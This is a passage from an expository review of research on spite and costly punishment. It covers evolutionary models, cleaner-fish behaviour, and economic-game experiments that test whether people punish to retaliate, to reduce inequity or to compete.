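| **Lead-seeker** | Harms | Harms | Stops |
| **Ill-wisher** | Harms | Harms | Harms if $\beta$ is above 3 |

Paying 3 to take 1 from a rival puts A further behind, so nobody would do it to get ahead. In the rewritten formula, a $\beta$ above 1 would mean that A put a negative weight on its own payoff. A's refusal to pay wouldn't rule out spite, because an ill-wisher with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would also refuse. A second test is to put A well ahead before offering the choice. If A still harmed the rival, it couldn't be only because A minds being behind, but A might still want the largest lead possible.

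*Punishment as a Means of Competition* discusses games in which players contribute to a shared pot and can then pay, at varying prices, to reduce each other's earnings. Free riders, who contribute little, paid only when a small cost to themselves would cut others' profits substantially. Cooperative players penalised free riders even when the penalty cost them as much as it took away. At that price the gap between the two players' earnings stays the same, so the cooperative players can't have been trying to get ahead of the free riders.

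If harm is free, the formula predicts that anyone with a $\beta$ above zero will do as much as they can and anyone with a $\beta$ below zero will do none. Kimbrough and Reiss found roughly this pattern, with most participants doing either no harm or the maximum. But the formula predicts the same behavior for a $\beta$ of 0.01 as for a $\beta$ of 2 when harm is free, so the result doesn't show how much these people would have given up to do harm.

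Karev treats $\beta$, the "degree of spite", as a trait and lets populations with different values compete. Selection drove $\beta$ to 0 in one prisoner's dilemma and to 1 in another. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, though both would do better if neither did.) The difference seems to depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Mutual defection gives each player 1 in the first game and −2 in the second, so subtracting a share of the partner's payoff lowers a player's total in the first game and raises it in the second. The result is therefore little evidence about whether harming others is advantageous.

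### Fair offers and spite in the ultimatum game

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, argue that harmful behaviour can help fair behaviour to evolve. They used a small version of the ultimatum game in which proposers offer either half the sum or a smaller share, here a tenth. Everyone plays both roles, which allows four strategies. Greedy players offer a tenth and accept a tenth. Easy-going players offer half and accept anything. Strict players offer half and reject a tenth. Spiteful players offer a tenth but reject a tenth when someone else offers it. (Apart from "spiteful", the names are not Forber and Smead's.)

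A responder who rejects an offer of a tenth loses 0.1, and the proposer loses 0.9. Rejecting can still benefit spiteful players if they meet other types more often than chance, because they then suffer fewer rejections themselves. Forber and Smead call this negative assortment and measure it by $r$, the probability that an individual's partner is chosen from the other types instead of at random. Harming others at a loss to oneself spreads when $r$ exceeds the ratio of the actor's loss to the victim's, which is 1/9 for these rejections and 1/3 for A's harm to B.

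Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting populations. Without assortment, 71% ended with everyone greedy and the rest with a mix of easy-going and strict players. With $r$ at 0.15, none ended with everyone greedy. About 73% ended in a mix of spiteful and easy-going players, and the average share of fair offers rose from 29% to 61%. They say this happened because fair players are harder to spite. A responder who rejected half the sum would lose as much as the proposer and so gain no relative advantage.

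The spiteful players themselves never make a fair offer. They drive out the greedy players, and easy-going players then persist beside them. In the resulting mix, rejections occur only when two spiteful players meet. When a spiteful player meets an easy-going one, it keeps nine tenths as proposer and accepts half as responder, which is ordinary selfishness. More assortment doesn't keep raising the share of fair offers, which falls to 44% when $r$ reaches 0.30.

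Strict and spiteful players reject the same offers, so an observer who sees only a rejection can't tell them apart. Both types seem to exist. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, looked at how people who reject unfair offers divide money when the other person has no say. Some divided it fairly, while others were spiteful.

In another model from 2014, Forber and Smead use "spite" for withholding help at a cost to oneself. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, sets out the payoffs. Helpers give their partner a benefit that leaves the partner with $b$ instead of 1, and spiteful individuals pay $a$ to withhold it. In a population of $N$, selection favours withholding when

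$$b > a(N-1) + 1$$

Spite again spreads only if the ratio of cost to harm, here $a/(b-1)$, is below $1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the population size. Oddly, this means that spite spreads more easily as help becomes more valuable. With $a$ at 0.1 and a population of 100, $b$ has to exceed 10.9. The advantage arises because individuals can't meet themselves, and Patel and colleagues would class such harm as selfish because in a small population it benefits the actor directly. Heydon found that spite does worse if two spiteful individuals incur an extra cost when they meet. If that cost is 1 and 20 of the 100 are spiteful, the threshold for $b$ rises to 29.9.

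### Prejudice and scarce resources

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, kept the first of these definitions, a low offer combined with a high demand, but dropped the assortment. In their model, some players are prejudiced. These players raise low offers and reduce high demands by an amount $e$ with each other, but offer less and demand more with everyone else. When the low and high values were 0.1 and 0.5, spite was rare in large populations under strong selection until $e$ reached 0.2, when it jumped to about half the population.

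The threshold is where prejudiced spiteful players begin to make deals with each other. At an $e$ of 0.25, they offer each other 0.35 and demand only 0.25, while still demanding half from outsiders. Their "spite" spreads once it no longer makes them lose deals with their own kind. This would also explain why Patra and colleagues saw no sharp rise when prejudiced players were hostile to outsiders but did not favour each other.

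In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) use "spite" for an outcome that two players produce together. One makes a low offer, the other demands a high share, and neither gets anything. They are dividing what they harvest from a renewable resource, so each deal depletes it and each failure to agree lets it recover. When the resource grew slowly, failed deals were common while it was depleted, and fair splits followed once it had recovered. When it grew quickly, there was less spite and fairness prevailed.

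When a deal fails, both players lose a round's income, but they can earn more in the long run if the resource recovers in the meantime. Suppose a depleted resource yields less than half as much as a full one. Two patient players who alternate between a failed deal and an equal split of the full harvest then earn more than two who split the smaller harvest every round. Since both gain overall from refusing to agree, the outcome is closer to mutual benefit than to spite.

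## What makes costly harm punishment?

Two players who refuse a deal can lose a round's income and earn it back later. Punishment, as biologists usually define it, also costs something now and pays later, but the repayment comes from a change in how the target behaves. Raihani and Bshary start from a definition that the zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker gave in 1995, which has three conditions:

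1. One individual cheats, meaning that it does something that leaves its partner with less than the partner would otherwise have had.
2. The partner accepts a temporary loss in order to make the cheat worse off.
3. The cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher, which raises the punisher's payoff.

Suppose A and B meet repeatedly, and B takes 2 units from A each time. A gives up 1 unit to make B lose 3. If B takes nothing at the next meeting, A has saved 2 units, for a net gain of 1, and the gain grows with each further meeting at which B takes nothing. If B keeps taking, A has lost 1 unit and gained no cooperation. Punishment that works is usually selfish in Hamilton's table because the punisher gains overall.

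Under this definition, an individual can "cheat" without breaking a rule. When groups of vervet monkeys meet, females have more to gain than males from a fight. Males punish females who start one, and females punish males who stay out of it. Raihani and Bshary describe this as a kind of negotiation, since each sex punishes the other for acting in its own interest.

### Cleaner fish

Cleaner fish eat parasites off other reef fish, their "clients", but they prefer the clients' protective mucus. A cleaner that bites off some mucus is cheating. According to *Social modulation of decision-making* (2013), cleaners rarely do this because a client may chase them or swim away. Chasing fits the definition well, since the client spends time and energy on it and gets better service afterwards. Swimming away is a less clear case because it also spares the client further bites, so it may benefit the client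 immediately.

Male cleaner fish also punish their female partners for cheating a client that the two are serving together. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012) describes an experiment in which model clients offered flake and prawn. Cleaners prefer prawn, so eating flake counted as cooperation. The more severely a male punished a female for cheating, the less likely she was to cheat again, and females cooperated less when males couldn't attack them. Females don't punish males, which are larger and dominant.

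The prospect of a chase also seems to have an effect. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (2021) tested 12 pairs and found that females ate an average of 4.5 flake items when the male could see them and 3.6 when he couldn't. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews evidence that hidden threats of this kind keep some animals cooperative, though they appear to be ineffective in others. Where they work, the punisher gets cooperation without having to punish, so an observer who counts only the chases will underestimate the benefit of being ready to punish.

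### Sanctions and third parties

Female coral gobies rank by size, and a dominant female may evict a subordinate that grows too close to her size. Raihani and Bshary had earlier classed this as a sanction, meaning harm that benefits the actor directly, even if the target's behaviour doesn't change. Eviction benefits the dominant female by removing a competitor, so the evicted fish doesn't have to learn anything.

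One way to tell a sanction from punishment is to imagine a target that cannot change its behaviour. A male cleaner fish would gain nothing by chasing a female who would cheat regardless, unless other females were watching, whereas the goby would gain just as much from the eviction.

The definition also assumes that the punisher is the one the cheat harmed, which biologists call second-party punishment. In third-party punishment, C sees B cheat A and harms B, leaving itself worse off. This looks harder to explain because C had nothing to recover. Raihani and Bshary think the puzzle comes mainly from assuming that C will never meet B again. If C later meets B, or somebody who saw the punishment, C may get better treatment as a result. They conclude that future meetings matter more than whether the punisher was the original victim.

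### Altruistic punishment and strong reciprocity

Laboratory games can rule out future meetings between the punisher and the person punished. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported that people would pay to punish others who contributed little to a shared pot, even when groups were reshuffled so that no two players met again. If a punished player then contributed more, the benefit went to that player's next group, not to the punisher. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment because the punisher bears the cost and other people receive the benefit.

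Gintis (2000) had already proposed a broader disposition, strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator tends to cooperate with others and to punish those who don't, even when neither kinship nor the prospect of returned favours can justify it. According to Fehr and Henrich, a substantial fraction of people repay gifts and punish unfairness in anonymous, one-off encounters with strangers. Supporters use strong reciprocity to explain why people cooperate in large groups of non-relatives. They argue that the disposition could have evolved because groups with more strong reciprocators did better than others.

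### A cost in the game and a cost over a lifetime

West and colleagues object to calling punishment "altruistic" because an hour-long game can't show that punishers have fewer offspring over their lifetimes. A tendency to punish might cost people money in the laboratory but still benefit them outside it, where they do meet the same people again. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) similarly argues that natural selection produces psychological mechanisms that work well on average, so researchers should explain why punishing generally benefits the punisher, rather than why someone punishes in an artificial game where it doesn't.

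West and colleagues also think that models of strong reciprocity leave out part of the punisher's gain. In these models, an act counts as altruistic if it leaves the actor worse off than the rest of its group. But whether a gene spreads depends on how well its carriers do compared with the whole population, and an individual can do worst in a successful group and still do better than most members of an unsuccessful one.

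In one model of cooperation, the more productive of two groups leaves more descendants. Suppose each group has ten members with 1 unit each. In one group, a single cooperator gives up its unit, which becomes 5 units shared equally among all ten. The cooperator ends with 0.5 units, the least in its group, and the others with 1.5 each. But its group now has 14 units, against 10 in the other. Suppose the poorer group leaves only 30% as many descendants as the richer one. The cooperator, with 0.5 of its group's 14 units, gets about 3.6% of the richer group's descendants. Each member of the poorer group gets a tenth of 30%, a number equal to 3% of the richer group's descendants. The cooperator therefore does better than the members of the other group, so its act was mutually beneficial. The same could be true of somebody who gives up resources to discipline a shirker and shares in the group's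 gain.

West and colleagues want biologists to work out the benefits of punishment before calling it selfish, altruistic or spiteful. In their terms, punishment is selfish if it raises cooperation in the punisher's group enough to leave the punisher better off overall. It is altruistic if it makes the target more helpful to the punisher's relatives, and it can be spiteful if it weakens individuals who compete with those relatives.

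They add that strong reciprocity is a proximate explanation of how people keep each other cooperating, but its supporters offer it as the ultimate explanation for why cooperation evolved. Saying that people copy successful punishers has the same weakness, because it doesn't explain why those punishers were successful.

### Models in which punishing helps the group

Defenders of altruistic punishment can reply that a model may count all the punisher's gains and still find a net cost. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, come close to doing this. Individuals in their model live in groups of 18 and can signal, at a price, that they are willing to punish. They punish only if enough others have signalled too. The cost of punishing a free rider falls as more members join in, so that each of $n$ punishers pays

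$$\frac{k}{n^2}$$

where $k$ is what a lone punisher would pay. Five punishers pay a twenty-fifth of $k$ each, or a fifth of it between them. In the main version of the model $k$ equals the target's loss, so one punisher acting alone pays as much as it takes away, while five together take away five times what they pay.

Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups with exactly as many punishers as it takes to keep everyone cooperating. If there are fewer, signaling lowers their fitness and brings no benefit, and if there are more, any one of them could have stopped punishing and still enjoyed the cooperation. When groups form at random, the population can settle at a mixture in which the two types do equally well. Boyd and colleagues say punishment at this point is not altruistic, since a punisher who gave it up would be no worse or better off. It benefits the group, though, because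 average fitness is higher than in a population without punishers.

Altruistic punishment becomes possible if punishers are somewhat more likely than chance to share a group. Boyd and colleagues found that punishment can also spread when rare if relatedness is at levels consistent with genetic data from hunter-gatherers, but not if groups form at random. This is a good answer to the complaint about accounting, because the comparison between punishing and not punishing includes the punisher's share of the group's gains. But it supports a kind of altruism that West and colleagues already accept, in which the benefits go disproportionately to others with the same genes.

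In other models the punisher needs no relatives. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) models individuals who punish free riders only some of the time. In a group of 25, if each member has a 10% chance of punishing, the chance that at least one will is about 90%, and cooperation can reach nearly 95%. Each member loses little enough by punishing that punishment can evolve without competition between groups. Raihani and Bshary suggest that punishing often resembles a "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone hopes somebody else will provide a shared benefit, but providing it alone is still better than going without.

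Raihani and Bshary point out that these models usually have to exclude retaliation and antisocial punishment (punishing people who cooperated at least as much as the punisher). When modellers allow either, punishment typically fails to support cooperation. Boyd and colleagues assume that a heavily outnumbered target won't retaliate. This is plausible when a group punishes, but less so when one person punishes alone, as in most experiments.

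### Punishment as competition

Punishers often draw level with their targets or overtake them, and Raihani and Bshary propose that this is the function of much human punishment. Punishers gain this benefit whether or not the target behaves better afterwards.

Suppose A and B begin with 10 units each and B steals 2 from A. A can then pay to fine B, and B loses three units for every unit A spends.

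| A pays | B loses | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose A has 4 less than B, and each unit A pays takes 3 from B. Paying 1 halves the gap, paying 2 closes it and paying 3 puts A ahead. If each unit took only 1 from B, the gap would stay at 4 however much A paid. Whether punishment can serve as competition therefore depends on the fee-to-fine ratio, which compares what the punisher pays with what the target loses. Many experiments use 1:3. Raihani and Bshary know of no biological reason for this ratio and note that it builds the competitive function into the game. Fines set as a percentage of the target's earnings have a related problem, since they take more from whoever has more, usually the free rider in these games.

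A smaller gap between A and B brings an evolutionary benefit only if they compete for the same food, mates or territory. Raihani and Bshary therefore expect selection to favour competitive punishment more strongly as competition becomes more local. The punisher might benefit directly, or it might lose offspring overall while its relatives gain, which would make the behaviour Hamiltonian spite. Any improvement in the target's conduct would then be an exaptation, a useful effect that the behaviour did not originally evolve to produce.

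Forber and Smead suggest a similar history in a later essay, *Punishment: What Is It Good For?* Harming others may have evolved as spite, and people may later have used it to enforce cooperation, oppressive norms and anything else penalties can sustain. This would help explain why people punish when it does no good and punish some groups more than others. The idea is hard to test, though, because a disposition that began as enforcement and then spread to new targets could produce the same pattern today.

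Raihani and Bshary would also redefine punishment as any act that lowers the immediate payoffs of both actor and recipient, regardless of what prompted it or what follows. This would let researchers identify punishment without first knowing its function. But every case in which A gives up 1 unit to reduce B's payoff by 3 would then count as punishment, including unprovoked malice, and researchers would need another word for harm done in response to a wrong. Reserving "punishment" for such responses is more useful for telling it from spite.

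### Whom, when and at what price

*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) divides explanations of punishment into those in which it maintains a group's norms and those in which it increases the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Competition is a third explanation. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation if it fully accounted for punishment.

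| | Getting better treatment | Upholding a norm (strong reciprocity) | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who punishes** | People who will deal with the target or the witnesses again | People who cooperate themselves | Anyone who can gain on the target, including free riders |
| **Whom they punish** | People likely to cheat them in future | Anyone who fails to cooperate | Anyone ahead or level, including cooperators |
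| **When** | While there are meetings to come and someone will learn of the fine | Whenever someone breaks the norm, even in a one-off meeting | Whenever a fine changes the gap, even in secret or in the last round |
| **At what price** | Any price that later cooperation will repay, including 1:1 | Even at 1:1, if the norm matters enough to them | Only when the target loses more than the punisher |

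In an ordinary game, these predictions mostly coincide. The cheater usually ends up with the most, so all three explanations imply that free riders will pay most of the fines. The predictions differ when a thief remains poorer than the victim, or when someone gets rich by helping. A competitor should punish the rich helper and leave the poor thief alone. Raihani and Bshary suggest that if people punish for this reason, others might avoid even harmless acts that put them ahead of their partners. They also expect competitive punishment to be more common when resources are scarce, because eliminating a rival is then more beneficial.

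More than one of the explanations can be true. One person may punish both to get better treatment from a colleague and to bring down a rival, and two people who fine the same cheat may have different reasons.

### Classifying a single fine

Suppose B takes 2 units from A, and A then gives up 1 unit to make B lose 3. Harming B is punishment in Clutton-Brock and Parker's sense if B then treats A well enough to make up for the unit A gave up. But harm can still be punishment when it fails in a particular case. A male cleaner fish that chases a female who never changes her behavior is still punishing her if males evolved to chase because chasing usually makes females cooperate.

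If B's behaviour never changes and all A gains is a smaller gap between them, the fine is weak spite. It would be selfish harm if the smaller gap won A a territory or a mate, and so more surviving young than it would otherwise have had.

To call the fine Hamiltonian spite, a biologist would have to show that it left both A and B with fewer offspring over their lifetimes, and that those who gained were genetically more similar to A than B is. B's theft might still provoke A to act, as in West and colleagues' category of spiteful punishment. A game played for points can help separate punishment from weak spite, but it can't identify Hamiltonian spite, because it measures neither lifetime reproduction nor relatedness.

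## Can experiments tell punishers from spiteful people?

In a game played for points or small sums, an experimenter can change one feature at a time and see who stops paying to harm others. Researchers have varied how much it costs to fine someone, who ends up ahead, what the target did, whether the punisher was the victim, and whether anyone would find out.

The definitions of punishment and psychological spite overlap, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose B cheats A, and A then pays to have B fined, although the two will never meet again. The fine is punishment because it responds to a wrong. If A wants B's loss for its own sake, it is also psychological spite. A game can't show whether A has that motive, but it can show whether A would have paid to hurt someone who had done nothing wrong. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*,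 call people spiteful only if they would, and treat the wish to hurt those who acted unfairly as retaliation.

### The price of a fine

When a player pays one token to take one token from another, the gap between their earnings stays the same. Falk and colleagues used this to test why people punish. They had 213 students in Zurich play a prisoner's dilemma once, in anonymous groups of three. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected, but a player always earned more by defecting, whatever the others did. Players could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. In some groups, each token spent took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the rest, each token spent took one token from either.

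| | Fine larger than its price | Fine equal to its price |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators who fined defectors** | 50 of 73 | 28 of 47 |
| **Defectors who fined other defectors** | 19 of 47 | No more than 1 of 46 |
| **Defectors who fined cooperators** | 16 of 47 | No more than 1 of 46 |

Cooperators hardly ever fined each other. When fines became less effective, cooperators still took about as much from defectors as before, which meant spending about two and a half times as much. They can't have been trying to get ahead of the defectors, or even to catch up. Defectors almost entirely stopped fining people once a fine could no longer change the gap in earnings.

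Players made these choices in advance, for every combination of moves the other two might make, and people may set heavier or lighter fines when planning than when responding to real moves. Falk and colleagues therefore repeated the version with effective fines, this time with 102 students who responded to the others' actual moves. Defectors still fined other players, and cooperators' fines were almost twice as heavy as theirs.

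Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators wanted to retaliate and that defectors wanted to increase their lead. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second is less certain, because the change that made a lead impossible also made harm more expensive. In the earlier formula for spite, A gives B's payoff a weight of $-\beta$. Spending one token to take 3⅓ from a cooperator is worthwhile if $\beta$ is above 0.3, but spending one to take one is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above 1. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.5 who simply liked to see others lose would therefore have stopped too. The defectors' behaviour rules out very strong ill will, but it doesn't separate people who want a lead from people with milder ill will.

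### Who ends up ahead

A victim of theft has lost something and often has less than the thief as well. Either could be the reason for punishing. Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to avoid unequal outcomes, and most of these experiments are about the dislike of having less than someone else. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt built an economic theory on it in 1999. A simple version is

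$$U_A = \pi_A - \alpha \max(\pi_B - \pi_A,\ 0)$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two players' payoffs and $\alpha$ is how much A minds each unit by which B is ahead. Suppose B is 4 units ahead, and A can pay 1 to make B lose 3. The gap shrinks by 2, so $U_A$ changes by $-1 + 2\alpha$, and A pays if $\alpha$ is above ½. A would pay again to close the remaining gap, and then stop. If B were level or behind from the start, A wouldn't pay at all.

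An inequity-averse player isn't malicious, because B's loss is only a way to close the gap. The player would rather close it by gaining 4 units while B loses nothing.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, kept the victim's loss constant and varied how much the thief ended up with. They recruited 560 people online and gave half of them, the potential victims, 70 cents each. A partner could steal 20 cents, and the potential victim could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the partner. Theft always left the victim with 50 cents, but it left the thief with 30, 50 or 90 cents, depending on the thief's starting amount. Of the victims, 24% punished, compared with 12% of people whose partners had stolen nothing. But theft made punishment more likely only when the thief ended up with more than the victim. Raihani and McAuliffe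 concluded that people punish because they dislike being worse off than a cheat, and found no evidence that they punish to get even for a loss.

A larger experiment did find such evidence. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, recruited 4,912 people in the United States for a similar game. Players could buy up to four fines at 5 cents each. Each fine took 15 cents from the partner for some players and only 5 cents for others. The table shows how many players bought at least one fine.

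| | 15-cent fines | 5-cent fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner did not steal** | 4% | 3% |
| **Partner stole but did not finish ahead** | 19% | 6% |
| **Partner stole and finished ahead** | 34% | 10% |

Inequity aversion doesn't explain why some victims punished thieves who were no better off than they were, or why some paid for fines that couldn't narrow the gap between them and the thief. It does help to explain why players punished more when the thief was ahead, though with 5-cent fines this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

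When a thief was ahead and the fines were effective, punishers' most common choice was to spend the amount that left both players equal. They did so about as often when equality was expensive as when it was cheap. Someone who wanted to get ahead of the thief would have spent more.

When the thief was level or behind, fines could only put the victim further ahead, and the people who punished mostly chose the harshest option. Bone and Raihani suggest that revenge may be more satisfying the more it hurts the thief, or that these players valued being ahead. Raihani and Bshary's later review favours competition as the explanation. The experiment can't be used to separate these explanations, because with 15-cent fines a heavier penalty always means both more revenge and a bigger lead. Too few people bought the 5-cent fines for Bone and Raihani to test which amounts of those were popular.

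Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, tried to find out why the two experiments disagreed. They ran the theft game with 2,400 people, most of them in the United States or India. Changing the starting sums made no clear difference, but the country did. American victims punished 11% of thieves who didn't finish ahead and 27% of those who did, while Indian victims punished 19% and 50%. But when thieves didn't finish ahead, Indian players punished them about as often as they punished partners who had stolen nothing.

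The 2012 study had combined players from both countries. Bone and colleagues separated them and found that the American players in that study had also punished thieves who didn't get ahead. The original finding that losses alone don't provoke punishment therefore seems to have come partly from averaging two groups who behaved differently. Only 176 Indian players were punishers in the new study, and people who do paid tasks online aren't representative of either country, so these results are weak evidence about national character.

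Experiments have also created inequality without any theft. In a game that Dawes and colleagues reported in 2007, players received random incomes and could then pay to raise or lower each other's. They took most from the richest players, who had neither earned their position nor harmed anyone. But Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found that people didn't reliably punish a partner who created inequality without making anyone worse off. Marczyk concludes that people respond mainly to the loss and only secondarily to the inequality. This fits the American results fairly well, since being robbed was enough to make some people punish, and being overtaken made many more do so. It doesn't explain why people in Dawes's game paid to lower the richest players' incomes, unless they would have used their money differently if the game had given them other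 options.

### Punishing people who cooperated

Retaliation and inequity aversion both explain antisocial punishment poorly, because the target cooperated at least as much as the punisher. The best-known evidence comes from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), who compared 16 groups of participants from different cities. Players contributed to a shared pot and could then fine each other. *Homo homini lupus* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) reports high levels of antisocial punishment in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, and lower contributions in places where it was more common. According to Raihani and Bshary, players in some societies were about as likely to punish cooperators as free riders.

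People can punish a cooperator without being spiteful. In a game with several rounds, a free rider who has just been fined may retaliate against whoever seems likely to have done it, or try to discourage the next fine. A player may even fine a generous partner to get them to give more. In 12 of the 16 groups, people who received antisocial fines showed no sign of contributing less afterwards. Sylwester and colleagues suggest that the targets, who didn't know who had fined them, may have assumed that a cooperator had done it and that they deserved it.

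Players in the one-round theft games could not be retaliating for an earlier fine, yet a few still paid to harm partners who had taken nothing. In the 2012 data, 16% of the Indian players and 3% of the Americans did so. Bone and colleagues think these players were competing for status. They note that researchers have found more antisocial punishment where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation are weak, and they suggest that rank may be worth more in those places.

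If antisocial punishers want to get ahead of others, they should stop when a fine costs them as much as it takes from the target. The defectors in Zurich did stop, but people in other experiments didn't. Egas and Riedl ran a game with Dutch speakers around the world and varied the price of fines. When a fine took three times what it cost, 28% of fines were antisocial. In two versions where fines took what they cost, the shares were 22.3% and 18.5%. Jeffrey Carpenter found that American free riders who punished cooperators ignored the price. Whether fines were 5 cents or 15 cents, Bone and Raihani's players were equally likely to punish partners who hadn't stolen.

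Raihani and Bshary describe antisocial punishment as extremely rare, compared with justified punishment, when a fine costs the punisher as much as it takes from the target. That is true of the Zurich experiment, but in Egas and Riedl's game about a fifth of the fines at that price were antisocial.

Egas and Riedl also included fines that cost three times what they took. Nobody could get ahead of another player by buying one, and the ill-wisher described earlier would buy one only if $\beta$ were above 3. Even so, 13% of the fines at this price were antisocial. People generally buy fewer fines when the price goes up, so this is probably 13% of a small number. Some of the players who bought them may have been angry about earlier fines, and others may have made a mistake. Bone and Raihani think mistakes might also account for the 3% to 4% of their players who punished honest partners. Malice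 may explain some of the punishment in these experiments, but they can't show how much.

### Victims and bystanders

Experiments can also test whether people who punish on their own behalf will punish on behalf of others. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi et al., 2017) compared how 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs behaved in two games. The first was an ultimatum game over 1,500 yen, in which an offer of 500 or less counted as unfair. In the second, the participant watched one person divide 1,500 yen with another, and could pay to take four times as much from the divider.

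Yamagishi and colleagues reasoned that only the first game threatens the participant's status. They therefore used the label "spiteful punishers" for people who rejected unfair offers to themselves but didn't punish unfairness to others. They then scored everyone on seven games in which players could be generous or selfish without affecting how anyone would treat them later. A score of zero is average.

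| | Number of people | Average score for generosity |
|---|---|---|
| **Punished only for others** | 61 | 0.53 |
| **Punished in both games** | 144 | 0.35 |
| **Rejected unfair offers only** ("spiteful") | 119 | −0.33 |
| **Did neither** | 129 | About −0.29 |

(The last score follows from the averages that Yamagishi and colleagues give for combined groups.)

The "spiteful" group was clearly more selfish than the people who punished in both games, and keener on the idea of exploiting a partner who cooperated. This result is useful because researchers had often treated any rejected offer as a sign of caring about fairness. But the people who punished nobody were about as selfish as the "spiteful" group, so a low score doesn't identify spite. It seems to go with an unwillingness to spend money on strangers, whether by giving it to them or by punishing someone who treated them badly.

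Rejection and punishment also differed in price. Rejecting an offer of 500 yen cost the responder 500 yen and the proposer 1,000, a ratio of 1:2. Punishing an unfair divider offered a better ratio, 1:4, so anyone who disliked other people's gains enough to reject the 500 yen should have been willing to punish the divider too. (This argument does not apply to offers below 300 yen, which cost less to reject.) People who rejected 500 yen but did not punish the divider must have had a motive specific to the proposer. They may have wanted revenge, disliked having less, or refused to accept a lower rank. All of these motives are narrower than ill will towards people in general.

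The brain evidence is weaker still. Yamagishi and colleagues found that two reward regions were larger in the "spiteful" group. The difference in the left caudate nucleus appeared with three brain atlases but only narrowly reached statistical significance in each. The nucleus accumbens was larger on the left with two atlases and on the right with the third.

Their method also assumes that spite plays no part when a bystander punishes. Martínez and Maner found otherwise in *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment*. In four studies, people who scored higher on spitefulness were more willing to pay to punish someone for being selfish to a third party, even after they controlled for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A desire for retribution statistically accounted for this link. In one of the studies, spiteful people were also more likely to punish generous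 behaviour, and a desire to threaten the target statistically accounted for that link.

A person can therefore have a spiteful disposition and also punish selfishness on a stranger's behalf. Such a person might appear in Yamagishi's table as an altruistic punisher. Similarly, Raihani and Bshary describe a study in which a bystander's envy predicted punishment better than outrage on the victim's behalf did.

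Bystanders who punish may also be protecting themselves. Krasnow (2016) disputes the popular view that third parties punish to keep a wrongdoer useful to the group, however much they lose by it. In an experiment by Krasnow and colleagues, described by Raihani and Bshary, people were more willing to punish someone for mistreating a stranger if they thought that person would mistreat them too. On this evidence, a bystander who pays to have a cheat fined may be trying to deter the cheat from mistreating them.

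Raihani and Bshary report that people in small, non-industrial societies are generally less willing than others to pay for punishment in these games. They cite Frank Marlowe and colleagues' finding that third-party punishment in particular is less common there. Applying Yamagishi's classification everywhere would therefore tend to label more people in small societies as spiteful, because fewer of them intervene in strangers' disputes. But villagers who know each other and settle quarrels by other means might stay out of a dispute to be polite.

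### Hidden fines and last rounds

Punishment can't teach the target anything if the target never hears of it, or win the punisher better treatment if the two won't meet again. Raihani and Bshary review several experiments in which people paid to punish under these conditions. They punished when the experimenter would not tell the target, in one-round games, in rounds they knew to be the last, or after deciding to end the relationship themselves. In several studies, people punished more in the last round than in earlier ones.

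This is strong evidence against the idea that people punish only after calculating what they will gain from better behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are spiteful. Someone who wanted revenge, or who wanted to close a gap in earnings, would also punish in secret. Either motive could also explain the increase in the last round, because nobody can retaliate after it.

Some bystanders punish more when others are watching. In a helping game by dos Santos and colleagues, players spent more on punishment when their future partners would learn of it, and those partners then helped them more. So some punishment may serve to deter onlookers as well as the target. This could apply to games with several players, where fining one free rider warns the rest, but Raihani and Bshary knew of no experiment that had tested whether players in such games punish for that reason.

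Being seen to punish can also harm the punisher. In another experiment, where groups could expel members, people paid to conceal that they had punished someone. Wanting secrecy could therefore mean that the punisher has a shameful motive, or merely that the group dislikes punishers.

### Habits from repeated life

The usual reply to these results, as with altruistic punishment, is that people bring habits into the laboratory that serve them well in everyday life, where they meet the same partners repeatedly and can rarely be sure that nobody will find out what they did. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* similarly questions the traditional inference that people who punish in one-round games must want retribution.

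Some evidence supports this reply. Bone and Raihani cite several studies in which people punished cheats less often in one-round games if they first had time to cool down. We would expect this if the urge to punish comes quickly and people can restrain it once they think about their situation. The last-round results are harder to explain this way. If players were acting as though the relationship would continue, they should punish about as much in the last round as before. An increase means that they noticed the end was coming and punished more because of it, whereas somebody who punishes to get cooperation later would punish less.

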